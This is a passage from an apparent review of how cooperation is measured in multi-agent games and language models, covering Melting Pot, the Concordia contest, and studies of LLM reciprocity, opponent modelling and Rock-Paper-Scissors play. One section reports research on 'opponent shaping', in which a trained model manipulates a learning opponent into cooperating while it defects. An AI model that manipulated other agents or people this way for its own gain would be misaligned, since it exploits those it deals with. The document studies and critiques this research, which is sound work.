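Clean Up, one of the games in Melting Pot, has seven players who earn rewards by eating apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. The designers intended these four scenarios to call for different behaviour:

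| Background players | Focal players | What a successful focal group does |
|---|---|---|
| Four that nearly always clean | Three | Eats and leaves the cleaning to the others |
| Three that never clean | Four | Keeps the river clean despite the free riders |
| Four that take turns, cleaning first | Three | Eats first, then cleans when the others eat |
| Four that take turns, eating first | Three | Cleans first, then eats when the others clean |

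The two turn-taking populations differ only in what they do first. A focal agent that played like Grim would defect permanently against the population that eats first, and would never discover that that population was about to clean.

High scores in training often did not carry over to the tests. Leibo and colleagues trained ordinary agents on their own rewards and "prosocial" agents on the group's average reward. In two coordination games, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well in training as the ordinary ones, but their test scores were closer to those of a random player. They had met only cooperative partners in training, and defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

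Results also depend on whose rewards the evaluation counts. Prosocial agents scored lower overall, but the background players usually earned more alongside them. An evaluation based only on the focal agents' rewards would count generosity as a failure whenever the benefit went to background players. In the scenario with four habitual cleaners, it even rewards free riding.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios and kept the focal population's average reward as the main measure. The weight of each scenario still affects the ranking, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledged for the original suite.

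### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference applied the Melting Pot approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five text-based settings, including price negotiations, a strike and an alliance between villages. All 25 teams had to use the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and submitted only the code around it, such as memory and prompts, so differences between entries came from that code.

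In most scenarios, agents could do well through mutual gain, which reduced the reward for exploiting generous partners. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers tested the entries on 14 other scenarios with unfamiliar background players. The best entries (five in some places in the paper, six in another) then joined the pool and played each other, so the final ranking no longer measured performance against a fixed population.

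The entries averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. The same three entries were the top three under Elo and several voting-based methods.

Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher in practice than in the final tests. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been too closely fitted to the practice scenarios. However, the background players in the practice scenarios were cooperative, while some of the final scenarios had uncooperative ones, so the drop could also reflect harder opponents. Running the same baseline agent on both sets of scenarios would help separate the two explanations.

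The average of 0.426 is also weak evidence about language models in general. Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, and it sometimes failed to produce relevant output. A low score could therefore reflect trouble following the task rather than a lack of cooperation.

### When opponents learn during the test

In all of these tests except the Concordia finals, the evaluator fixed the opponents' rules in advance. If opponents learn from the matches, the focal agent can change the pool during the evaluation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model to do this deliberately. Opponent shaping means acting to influence what an opponent learns, not only its next move.

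Both players were copies of a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. The ordinary learner saw the result of the previous round and updated itself after every 20-round game to earn more in that game. The shaper played five such games in a row before updating itself, and aimed for the highest total across all five. It could therefore raise its total by giving up points in an early game, if this taught the opponent a habit that the shaper could use later. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes from the whole sequence.

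The table shows average points per round after training. Where the players chose differently, the payoffs list the one who gained more first.

| Game | Payoffs | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate 3, both defect 1, otherwise 4 and 0 | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | Winner 1, loser −1 | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
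| Chicken | Both swerve 2, neither swerves −5, otherwise 3 and 1 | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | Both hunt stag 4, both hunt hare 1, otherwise 3 and 0 | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus | As above, but the shaper gets 6 when both cooperate | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. The payoffs imply that an ordinary learner playing against the shaper cooperated in at least 96 per cent of rounds, while the shaper nearly always defected. The learner's high cooperation rate reflected exploitation, since the learner could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round by defecting.

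Shaping can also benefit both players. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hare, but pairs that included a shaper consistently settled on hunting stag, the better outcome for both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus, both players learned to cooperate even though the ordinary learner's own payoffs had not changed.

In one of several controls, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a count of earlier outcomes to see whether the extra information alone explained the shaper's success. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players still earned 1.00. In Chicken, the result depended on the opponent's initial behaviour rather than on the extra information. The better-informed player first earned 2.60 points to its opponent's 1.38, but it earned 1.00 to the opponent's 3.00 when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the opponent's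 moves, which also changed how the opponent initially behaved.

This control does not fully isolate the cause, because the shaper's count continued across all five games and it aimed for a longer-term total, while the ordinary learner's count restarted with every game. Testing a learner with the continuing count but the short-term aim would show whether the continuing count is enough on its own.

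Other checks varied the opponent and the prompt. The shaper earned at least 3.95 points a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. Presenting the payoffs as a table reduced its score to 3.50, still more than mutual cooperation would earn. The researchers trained a new shaper for each opponent, so the results show that the training method works from different starting points, but not that one trained shaper could exploit an opponent it had not trained against.

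Anyone comparing agents against learning opponents also has to control what those opponents have already learned. If two agents play the same learner in turn, the second faces an opponent that has already learned from playing the first. Restarting the learner from the same point for each agent makes the comparison fair, although the learner may still end up playing very differently against each one.

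## Experiments on how language models answer cooperation and defection

A language model can play a repeated game without training on it. The experimenter describes the rules in a prompt, adds a record of the earlier rounds and asks for the next move. The experimenter can then estimate the model's reciprocation rate p, forgiveness rate q and reactivity r = p − q by sorting its moves by what the opponent did in the previous round.

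### How much models differ

Affonso estimated p and q for 25 models from ten games about cooperation. Four were versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs, and three were public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. The other three involved a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a bar worth visiting only when fewer than 60 per cent of people go. Affonso labelled the moves with neutral letters and varied the letters and their order so that a preference for one letter would not distort the results. Each match lasted ten rounds, which gave nine responses to an opponent's move.

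The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |

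The models cover most of the range from non-reactive to fully reactive. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are close to Tit for Tat. GPT-5 Nano behaves almost the same whatever its opponent does, and DeepSeek R1 is in between.

The models differ much more in how they respond to cooperation than in how they respond to defection. Twenty of the 25 cooperated after fewer than 10 per cent of their opponents' defections, while the rate of cooperation after an opponent cooperated (p) ranged from 2.1 to 92.8 per cent. The models' measured cooperation rates would therefore vary much more against a pool of cooperators than against a pool of defectors, where most of the models would look alike.

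Affonso calls GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash unconditional defectors and says their play does not vary with the social context. This is roughly right for GPT-5 Nano but too strong for GPT-5 Mini, which was nearly four times as likely to cooperate after its opponent cooperated as after its opponent defected. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference, given 1,195 responses to cooperation and 2,531 to defection. An agent that rarely cooperates can only have a small r, so a value near zero does not rule out a real reaction.

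Llama 3.3 70B's negative r is also too large to be explained by chance, but it could come from pooling the ten games. Suppose a model ignores its opponents and cooperates 10 per cent of the time in one game and 30 per cent in another. If opponents cooperate 60 per cent of the time in the first game and 20 per cent in the second, the pooled figures are a p of 15 per cent and a q of 23 per cent, almost exactly Llama's rates. Separate estimates for each game would show whether Llama really responds in this contrarian way.

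Pooling is a less plausible explanation for Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour. Affonso found that, in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma alone, Anthropic's frontier models cooperated in every round with Always Cooperate and far less often with Always Defect.

### The pools behind the 48-fold gap

Affonso's headline result, the 48-fold gap in cooperation between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, compares averages over different opponent pools. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine models that played only scripted opponents, with one match planned for each combination of game and opponent. GPT-5 Nano was one of sixteen that also played each other, with five matches planned per combination. Even within each group, the results come from different sets of matches, since the number of cooperation matches per model ranged from 56 to 90 among the nine and from 262 to 616 among the sixteen.

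The scripted pool also gives some rules extra weight. One of its 13 strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, mirror, copies the opponent's last action, as Tit for Tat does. Anti-mirror and reverse Tit for Tat both do the opposite of the opponent's last action. Eight of the 13 never defect first, assuming that mirror and a majority-following rule open with cooperation, as such rules usually do. Those eight would always cooperate with a model that never defects first.

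Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to an opponent's cooperation 72 per cent of the time, compared with only 31 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. The difference in their opponent pools may explain part of this gap. The models' own behaviour also caused some of it, because an opponent like Tit for Tat cooperates with Claude Opus 4.6 and defects against GPT-5 Nano.

We can use the measured p and q to estimate how both models would behave if they faced the same mix of moves. Affonso does not make this calculation. The figures below leave out the first round.

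| Opponents' moves | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 Nano | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 92.8% | 2.1% | 44 | 91 points |
| Half cooperative | 48.7% | 1.6% | 31 | 47 points |
| All defections | 4.5% | 1.0% | 4.5 | 3.5 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 is more cooperative in every row, so the mix of opponents affects the size of the gap but not its direction. With the same two models and the same measured rates, an evaluator could report a ratio of 4.5 or 44, depending on the mix. The headline figure of 48 lies outside this range because it compares a model whose opponents mostly cooperated with one whose opponents mostly defected.

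The calculation assumes that each model's p and q are the same against every opponent and in all ten games, but they probably vary. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated with Always Cooperate in every round of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, which is more than its pooled p of 92.8 per cent would predict.

The first round also matters in short matches. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in all its opening moves, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 2.4 per cent of its own. Counting the first round of a ten-round match raises the ratio of their cooperation rates against constant defectors from 4.5 to about 12 and leaves the ratio against constant cooperators at about 44.

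Ratios are also imprecise when one of the rates is close to zero. GPT-5 Nano's p of 2.1 per cent is based on about 22 cooperative moves. Even if every response were independent, sampling error in that one figure could put the ratio of 44 anywhere from about 29 to 66, but it would hardly change the difference of 91 percentage points.

The mix of opponents can reverse a ranking as well as widen the gaps in it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, both in the group of sixteen, had similar overall cooperation rates of 39.8 and 36.6 per cent. Based on their measured p and q, DeepSeek R1 would cooperate more than Claude Haiku 4.5 when opponents cooperate less than half the time, and less when they cooperate more than half the time. If opponents cooperate 10 per cent of the time, the estimated cooperation rates are 26 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 11 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. If opponents cooperate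 90 per cent of the time, the estimates are 48 and 62 per cent.

### Whether the "grudge-holders" hold grudges

Affonso sorts the models into types by p and q. A model with a p above 60 per cent is a "strict reciprocator" if its q is below 10 per cent and a "grudge-holder" if its q is below 3 per cent. Affonso classes Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as grudge-holders and likens them to Grim.

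Grim and Tit for Tat both have a q of zero, so a low q is not evidence of Grim in particular. The two strategies differ only after an opponent has defected and then cooperated again.

A difference of only a few moves can also separate the labels. Gemini 3 Pro's q of 2.8 per cent represents about five cooperative moves in 181 responses. Claude Opus 4.5, a strict reciprocator, has a q of 4.1 per cent, or about seven in 172. GPT-4.1 meets both cut-offs for a grudge-holder, with a p of 72.2 per cent and a q of 1.5 per cent, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

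A model that holds a grudge keeps defecting after its opponent has cooperated again, which lowers p. The three Gemini models have a p well below 100 per cent, but defecting because the game is about to end could also lower it. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in round ten, the last round, whatever its opponent had done. If opponents cooperated as often before that round as before the others, leaving it out would raise Gemini 3 Pro's p from 77.5 to about 87 per cent. Much of its apparent grudge would then be a response to the end of the game.

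Affonso's pool already includes an opponent that could distinguish Tit for Tat from Grim. Suspicious Tit for Tat defects in round one and then copies the other player. In a ten-round match against it, Tit for Tat would alternate between cooperation and defection, cooperating five times, while Grim would cooperate once. The Gemini models' moves in these matches would be more informative than their overall q.

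There is more direct evidence for GPT-4, a much older model. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), it played against an agent that defects once and then cooperates. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after a single defection, even if the other player later cooperated. This behaviour rules out Tit for Tat but is consistent with both Grim and Pavlov. Distinguishing between those two would require a further test, such as a match against Always Defect.

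### Earlier tests against random opponents

Before Affonso's study, *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested three models against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The probability ranged from 0 to 1, with 100 matches of 100 rounds at each setting. Since these opponents ignored the model's moves, any relationship between the two players' cooperation had to come from the model.

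If a model used a last-move rule, its cooperation rate would rise in a straight line with the opponent's. None of the three models produced one:

- **Llama 3 70B** cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time with every opponent that ever defected, and nearly 100 per cent of the time with one that never did.
- **Llama 2 70B** hardly cooperated until the opponent's rate passed 40 per cent, and its own rate then climbed steeply, fastest at between 60 and 70 per cent.
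- **GPT-3.5** cooperated 20 to 40 per cent of the time with opponents that mostly defected, and did not reach full cooperation even with one that always cooperated.

A single p and q would describe Llama 3 particularly badly. A straight line between its cooperation rates at the two extremes would predict about 90 per cent cooperation with an opponent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time, but the measured rate was below 30 per cent. Grim fits much better, because it would cooperate in about ten rounds out of 100 against that opponent.

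Fontana and colleagues also calculated which of eight standard strategies best matched each model's moves. Llama 3 was closest to Grim however often its opponent cooperated. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were closest to Grim when opponents cooperated less than about 60 per cent of the time, and to Always Cooperate when they cooperated more. A strategy specifies a move for every history of play, so a model whose best match changes with its opponent is following neither strategy. An evaluator who had used only mostly cooperative opponents would have called Llama 2 an unconditional cooperator.

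Even the match with Grim is uncertain, because the prompts listed only the ten most recent rounds, along with running totals. An opponent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time defects at least once in about 65 per cent of ten-round stretches. A model that defected whenever the listed rounds included a defection would therefore look much like Grim, even without following Grim's rule of never cooperating again after a defection.

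Fontana and colleagues tested Llama 2 against Always Defect before choosing how much history to include in the prompt. With the whole history, Llama 2 began to defect consistently after five to ten rounds, but it then returned to cooperating, and cooperated fully after round 50. With the history limited to ten rounds, it kept defecting. The researchers expected a competent player to defect against this opponent, so they used the ten-round limit in the main experiment. The choice is reasonable, but Llama 2's forgiveness rate therefore depends on how much of the match the prompt displays. A ten-round match could also have missed the return to cooperation.

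One disadvantage of random opponents is that always defecting scores highest against them. A model that identified this policy and followed it would have an r of zero, just like a model that ignored its opponent's moves.

### Generous and extortionate opponents

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models against opponents that respond to the models' moves. The opponents were four zero-determinant strategies, two generous and two extortionate. Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each opponent.

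The generous opponents start by cooperating and always cooperate after the model cooperates. The extortionate ones start by defecting, never cooperate right after the model defects, and sometimes defect even after it cooperates. A model can earn points by cooperating with an extortionate opponent, but the opponent earns more.

Jung and colleagues calculated two measures. One is the model's cooperation rate with generous opponents minus its rate with extortionate ones. The other, the drop after exploitation, compares the model's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation with its rate after it cooperated and the opponent defected. The table also includes three scripted strategies for comparison, with values calculated from the opponents' published rules.

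| Agent | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Grim (calculated) | +0.97 | +1.00 |
| Tit for Tat (calculated) | +0.89 | +1.00 |
| Always Cooperate (calculated) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Qwen3-8B reacted to exploitation almost as sharply as Tit for Tat does, but it distinguished much less between generous and extortionate opponents. In its written reasoning, it sometimes calculated the expected payoff for the current round alone, which always favours defection. This may explain the weaker distinction, because unprovoked defections reduce its cooperation with generous opponents directly and also lead those opponents to defect in return.

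The drop after exploitation improves on a comparison of p and q because it holds the model's own previous move fixed. It still cannot distinguish Grim from Tit for Tat, which both score 1. Those two strategies differ after a round in which the agent defected and the opponent cooperated, so publishing the model's cooperation rate after such rounds would distinguish them.

Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. This resembles the contrarian pattern that Affonso found in Llama 3.3 70B. Pooling different games cannot explain the pattern here, because there was only one game. However, the result only weakly supports Affonso's, because the two models differ greatly in size.

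A score near zero on the generous-minus-extortionate measure can mean that a model cooperates with everyone or that it defects against everyone. A model can also score high without recognising extortion. Grim scores +0.97 simply because extortionate opponents defect in the first round and generous ones don't.

Jung and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason adapt to their opponents, while ordinary instruction-tuned models mostly do not. The three reasoning models (Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo) averaged +0.29, and the other two averaged −0.03. But Olmo scored lower than Gemma, an instruction-tuned model, so the difference between the groups comes entirely from Qwen and DeepSeek. Two or three small models per group are too few for a general claim about how reasoning training affects reactivity.

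The researchers also added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. Qwen3-8B's difference between generous and extortionate opponents rose from +0.53 to +0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. Its drop after exploitation hardly changed. The summary of results compares the +0.80 with the reasoning group's average of +0.29, although Qwen was the only model in that group to receive the reminder. This makes the effect look nearly twice as large. With the reminder, Llama 3.1 8B's results changed little, from −0.12 to −0.10 and from −0.28 to −0.18.

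Models that barely reacted over 30 rounds did respond to a written description of an opponent. In separate single-round games, Jung and colleagues gave each opponent a reputation score and a short history. The instruction-tuned models cooperated 37 percentage points more often with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones, and the reasoning models 53 points more often. Models may respond more easily to a summary of an opponent's conduct than to the conduct itself over a match.

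### Stated contributions and play over rounds

In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared these two kinds of response in a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the group as a whole gains. All the models were from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family and ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

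In one experiment, Teo told the model how much the other three players would contribute on average and asked how much it would contribute. The stated amount ranged from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of two, and the model answered 20 times at each amount. The slope of its answers against the stated amount plays the same role as r. A slope of 0.5 means the model adds half a token for each extra token in the others' average contribution.

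| Model size | Slope across five temperature settings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| 7 billion | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| 32 billion | 0.47 to 0.70 |
| People who contribute conditionally | 0.5 to 0.7 |

Larger models reacted more to the other players, and the largest was close to the human range. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model reacted, with slopes all around three standard errors above zero, so Teo overstates the result in describing the smaller models as playing a fixed level regardless of the others.

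In the repeated game, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose on average at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Teo infers that the models can respond to what others do but do not update their play during a game.

The trend over rounds is weak evidence for that conclusion, because each group appears to have consisted of copies of one model with the same settings. Suppose every player contributes 5 tokens plus half of what the others averaged in the previous round. If all four start at 10 tokens, they stay at 10, even though each is reacting with a slope of 0.5. If they start at 6, their contributions rise to 8, then 9, then 9.5. Reactive players grouped with copies of themselves could therefore produce flat or rising contributions.

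A better test would place one model among scripted partners whose contributions fall at the human rate of 0.91 tokens per round. A model that applied a slope of 0.5 throughout would lower its own contribution by about 0.45 tokens per round. If its contribution stayed steady instead, Teo's conclusion would be much more convincing.

Teo's evidence about the end of the game is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how the partners behave. When the prompt announced the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at four of the five temperature settings. Yet the instruction-tuned version of this model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round than when it had a fixed length. Gemini 3 Pro switched completely to defection in round ten, so some language models do change their behaviour in the final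 round.

### Newer models

A limited search found no published p and q from move-by-move play for any model released since mid-2026. Several recent papers study older or smaller models. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, for example, uses a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano therefore should not be taken as estimates for their successors. Affonso found large changes between generations. Google's Flash models went from 8.3 per cent cooperation in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3.

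Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared open models with people. In one setup, a model that could remember earlier rounds played against a model without memory, and was told that its opponent would keep changing. Several models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent for people. The overall rate is not enough to tell whether the models cooperate with anyone or were returning the cooperation of unusually friendly opponents.

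In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used a different method to test four newer Chinese models. Each model wrote strategies in ordinary language, with instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. GPT-5.4 Mini turned all the strategies into code, so that differences in the models' programming skill would not affect the comparison. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds. The table shows how often each model's neutral strategies cooperated and how often its aggressive strategies cooperated with each other.

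| Model | Neutral against aggressive | Neutral against cooperative | Aggressive against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.4% | 100% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 34.6% | 100% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.4% | 100% | 11.9% |

The neutral strategies were clearly reactive for all four models. Qwen3-Max's neutral strategies cooperated with aggressive opponents in about one round in 1,000, as Tit for Tat or Grim would against Always Defect. This does not necessarily mean that Qwen3-Max writes less forgiving strategies than GLM-5.1.

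But each model's strategies played only against other strategies by the same model, so the four models had different opponent pools. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated with anyone, while GLM-5.1's cooperated with neutral opponents about 32 per cent of the time. A plain Tit for Tat would therefore have cooperated far more in GLM-5.1's pool than in Qwen3-Max's. Running all the neutral strategies against one shared set of aggressive opponents would show how much of the difference between models comes from the strategies themselves. Even then, the results would describe the strategies a model writes on request, which may differ from how it plays when it chooses each move itself.

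## Experiments on whether language models adapt to the kind of opponent

A model can respond strongly to its opponent's last move without working out what kind of opponent it faces. Suppose it meets Always Cooperate in one match and Tit for Tat in another, and both have cooperated so far. If the model copies each opponent's last move, it cooperates with both. It can also easily predict their next moves by assuming they will keep cooperating. Inferring each opponent's rule is harder because the two differ only in how they respond to a defection, so the model may have to defect once to tell them apart. It then has to choose well given what it has inferred, which in a long match means defecting against Always Cooperate and cooperating with Tit for Tat.

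The measured p and q describe only how a model responds to the last move. A high score does not show that the model has the other abilities either, because a fixed strategy may happen to suit the opponents in the pool.

### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested these abilities separately in a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players pick one of two places. The seeker gains a point if they pick the same place and loses one if they don't, and the hider's points are the reverse. A match lasts 50 rounds, so scores run from −50 to 50. A player who picks at random scores zero on average against any opponent.

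Most of the opponents were programs. Three were simple: a biased random player, a Q-learning program that favours actions that have brought high rewards, and a program that plays win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov). The others were recursive learners. A level-0 learner estimates how often the model picks each place. Higher-level learners treat the model as a learner of some lower level and try to predict what it has learned. Because these opponents were programs, the researchers knew exactly what each one predicted the model would do and how likely that opponent was to pick each place.

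The table shows one model's average scores against ten opponents over 20 live matches in each role. It was the small open model Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning and 600 reinforcement learning updates.

| Opponent | In the training data | Score as seeker | Score as hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Biased random | Yes | +8.5 | +8.9 |
| Q-learning | Yes | +6.5 | +3.1 |
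| Level-0 learner | Yes | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Level-1 learner | Yes | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Level-2 learner | Yes | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Level-3 learner | No | −1.2 | +0.5 |
| Level-4 learner | No | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Level-5 learner | No | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | −8.6 | −17.5 |

An evaluator who tested the model only against win-stay, lose-shift would conclude that it adapts very well, since it won 88 per cent of rounds as seeker and 83 per cent as hider. Tested only against the level-2 learner, the model would look no better than a coin-flipper, whose average score over 20 matches would fall within about 3 points of zero 95 per cent of the time. Tested only against GPT-5.4, it would look worse than a coin-flipper, because an opponent can win consistently only if the model's choices are predictable.

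Averaging the model's scores equally over all ten opponents would hide these differences. The averages are +4.1 as seeker and +2.4 as hider, which suggests a modest general ability, but they fall to +0.3 and −1.0 when the win-stay, lose-shift opponent is left out.

The high scores against win-stay, lose-shift are also weak evidence of adaptation, because an agent can beat that opponent without tracking its moves. Suppose a seeker looks on the left. If the hider was there, it lost and moves right, and if it was on the right, it won and stays. Either way, it will be on the right next, so the seeker should switch. By the same reasoning, a hider should switch every round. An agent that alternates therefore wins every round after the first and scores 48 or 50.

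The trained model scored lower, so it did not do this perfectly, and Xie and colleagues do not report how often it switched. But an untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored exactly 48 against win-stay, lose-shift in all 20 matches in one role, the same score an alternating player would get after losing the first round. The same model averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider against the level-2 learner.

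The model had not trained against GPT-5.4 or the learners at levels 3 to 5, but it lost to GPT-5.4 and roughly broke even with the learners, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the losses. A habit of switching too often could explain both the losses to GPT-5.4 and the wins against win-stay, lose-shift, if GPT-5.4 detected the pattern. The model's sequences of moves would show whether this happened.

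The results do not show what reinforcement learning contributed, because the researchers had no matching results from before it began. Between updates 100 and 600 of training, the model improved as seeker against GPT-5.4, from −14.1 to −8.6, but got worse as hider, from −7.3 to −17.5.

### Prediction on fixed histories

In live play, a model's choices change what its opponent does next, so two models soon face different histories. Xie and colleagues therefore also gave models recorded histories and asked for the probability of the opponent's next action. They compared each forecast with the true probability from the program. The figures below are root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

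Fine-tuning improved the model's play without making its predictions accurate. In live play against the level-2 learner, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B lost by an average of 13.5 points a match as seeker and 14.4 as hider. After training on recorded histories labelled with the winning move, it won by 2.3 points as seeker and lost by only 1.2 as hider. Random play would have produced a similar improvement, so the model may only have become harder to predict. A second version, which also learned to write down its prediction before choosing, improved in live play too. On fixed histories, however, its forecasts were off by 36 points, compared with 41 for the untrained model and 23 for a constant forecast of 50 per cent. This test used six short matches and read the forecasts from the model's confidence in its next word, so it is better evidence that the forecasts were poor than of exactly how poor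 they were.

Training the model directly on the opponent's probabilities worked much better, as long as the prompt also specified the opponent's type and settings. The error on new matches fell from 28 points to 10. Removing that information on another set of matches raised the error from 11 points to 23. The model had learned to predict an opponent described in the prompt, but it could not reliably identify an opponent from the history.

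After further training in which half the examples omitted the information, the error without it fell to 18 points. Equally long training that always included the information gave an error of 22 points in the same test. Forecasts improved for the level-1 and level-2 learners but got worse for the level-0 learner, so a different mix of opponents could have made the same training look more or less successful.

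### Supplying the opponent's belief

Results for GPT-5.4 suggest more clearly that the difficulty lies in working out the opponent's rules. When Xie and colleagues gave it the exact rules of the recursive learners, it calculated the opponent's probabilities almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases. When it had neither the rules nor the opponent's identity, its forecasts were off by about 25 points. Asking it to state the opponent's belief first made no clear difference, and the beliefs it stated were less accurate than a constant guess.

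A predictor that the researchers trained for this task on similar matches was off by only 14 points on the same observations, so the history did contain useful information. However, GPT-5.4 had no such training.

The researchers then replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of the opponent's belief with the correct one. The model chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36, and its expected loss from wrong choices fell by 0.19 points a round. Beliefs taken from other matches did not help in the same way, so the benefit came from the content of the belief rather than from having an extra number in the prompt.

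This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can use a correct belief, but the right choice follows almost directly from the belief. If a hiding opponent expects the model to look on the left, it will probably hide on the right, so the model should look there. The 54 decisions also came from only six matches with fixed histories. In live play, the opponent would learn from the model's improved choices, and the advantage might shrink.

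### Two rule-based bots in Rock-Paper-Scissors

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared how language models and people play Rock-Paper-Scissors against two simple bots. Both bots respond to the result of the previous round. "Upgrading" means switching to the move that beats one's previous move, and "downgrading" means switching to the move that loses to it.

| | After the bot wins | After the bot loses |
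|---|---|---|
| **Stay-upgrade bot** | Repeats its move | Upgrades |
| **Downgrade-stay bot** | Downgrades | Repeats its move |

Each bot follows its rule 80 per cent of the time and picks at random after a draw. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 played three 50-round matches against each bot. The table gives average wins minus losses per match.

| Player | Against stay-upgrade | Against downgrade-stay |
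|---|---|---|
| People | +2.01 | +6.42 |
| All six models | +4.50 | −6.44 |
| GPT-4o | +12.33 | −6.33 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +7.00 | −20.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6.00 | +0.67 |
| o1 | +5.33 | −6.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −3.67 | −5.67 |

A single fixed habit could explain why the models look better than people against one bot and much worse against the other. Zheng and colleagues found that the models tended to downgrade after a loss and that this tendency hardly changed between bots. Suppose a model plays rock, loses to paper, and downgrades to scissors. It will usually beat the stay-upgrade bot, which tends to repeat paper, and lose to the downgrade-stay bot, which tends to switch to rock. So the +4.50 is not good evidence that the models had detected the bot's rule.

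People adjusted more, repeating a winning move over 20 percentage points more often against the downgrade-stay bot. This is the right response because that bot usually repeats a losing move. A player who knew either bot's rule could win about 30 more rounds than it lost in each match, but nobody came close to that.

The group averages are too far from zero to be chance, but most of the figures for individual models could be. A random player's average over three matches would fall within about 6.5 of zero 95 per cent of the time. DeepSeek R1's average of −20.33 is well outside that range, a heavy loss to a rule that can be described in one line, despite the model's training in step-by-step reasoning.

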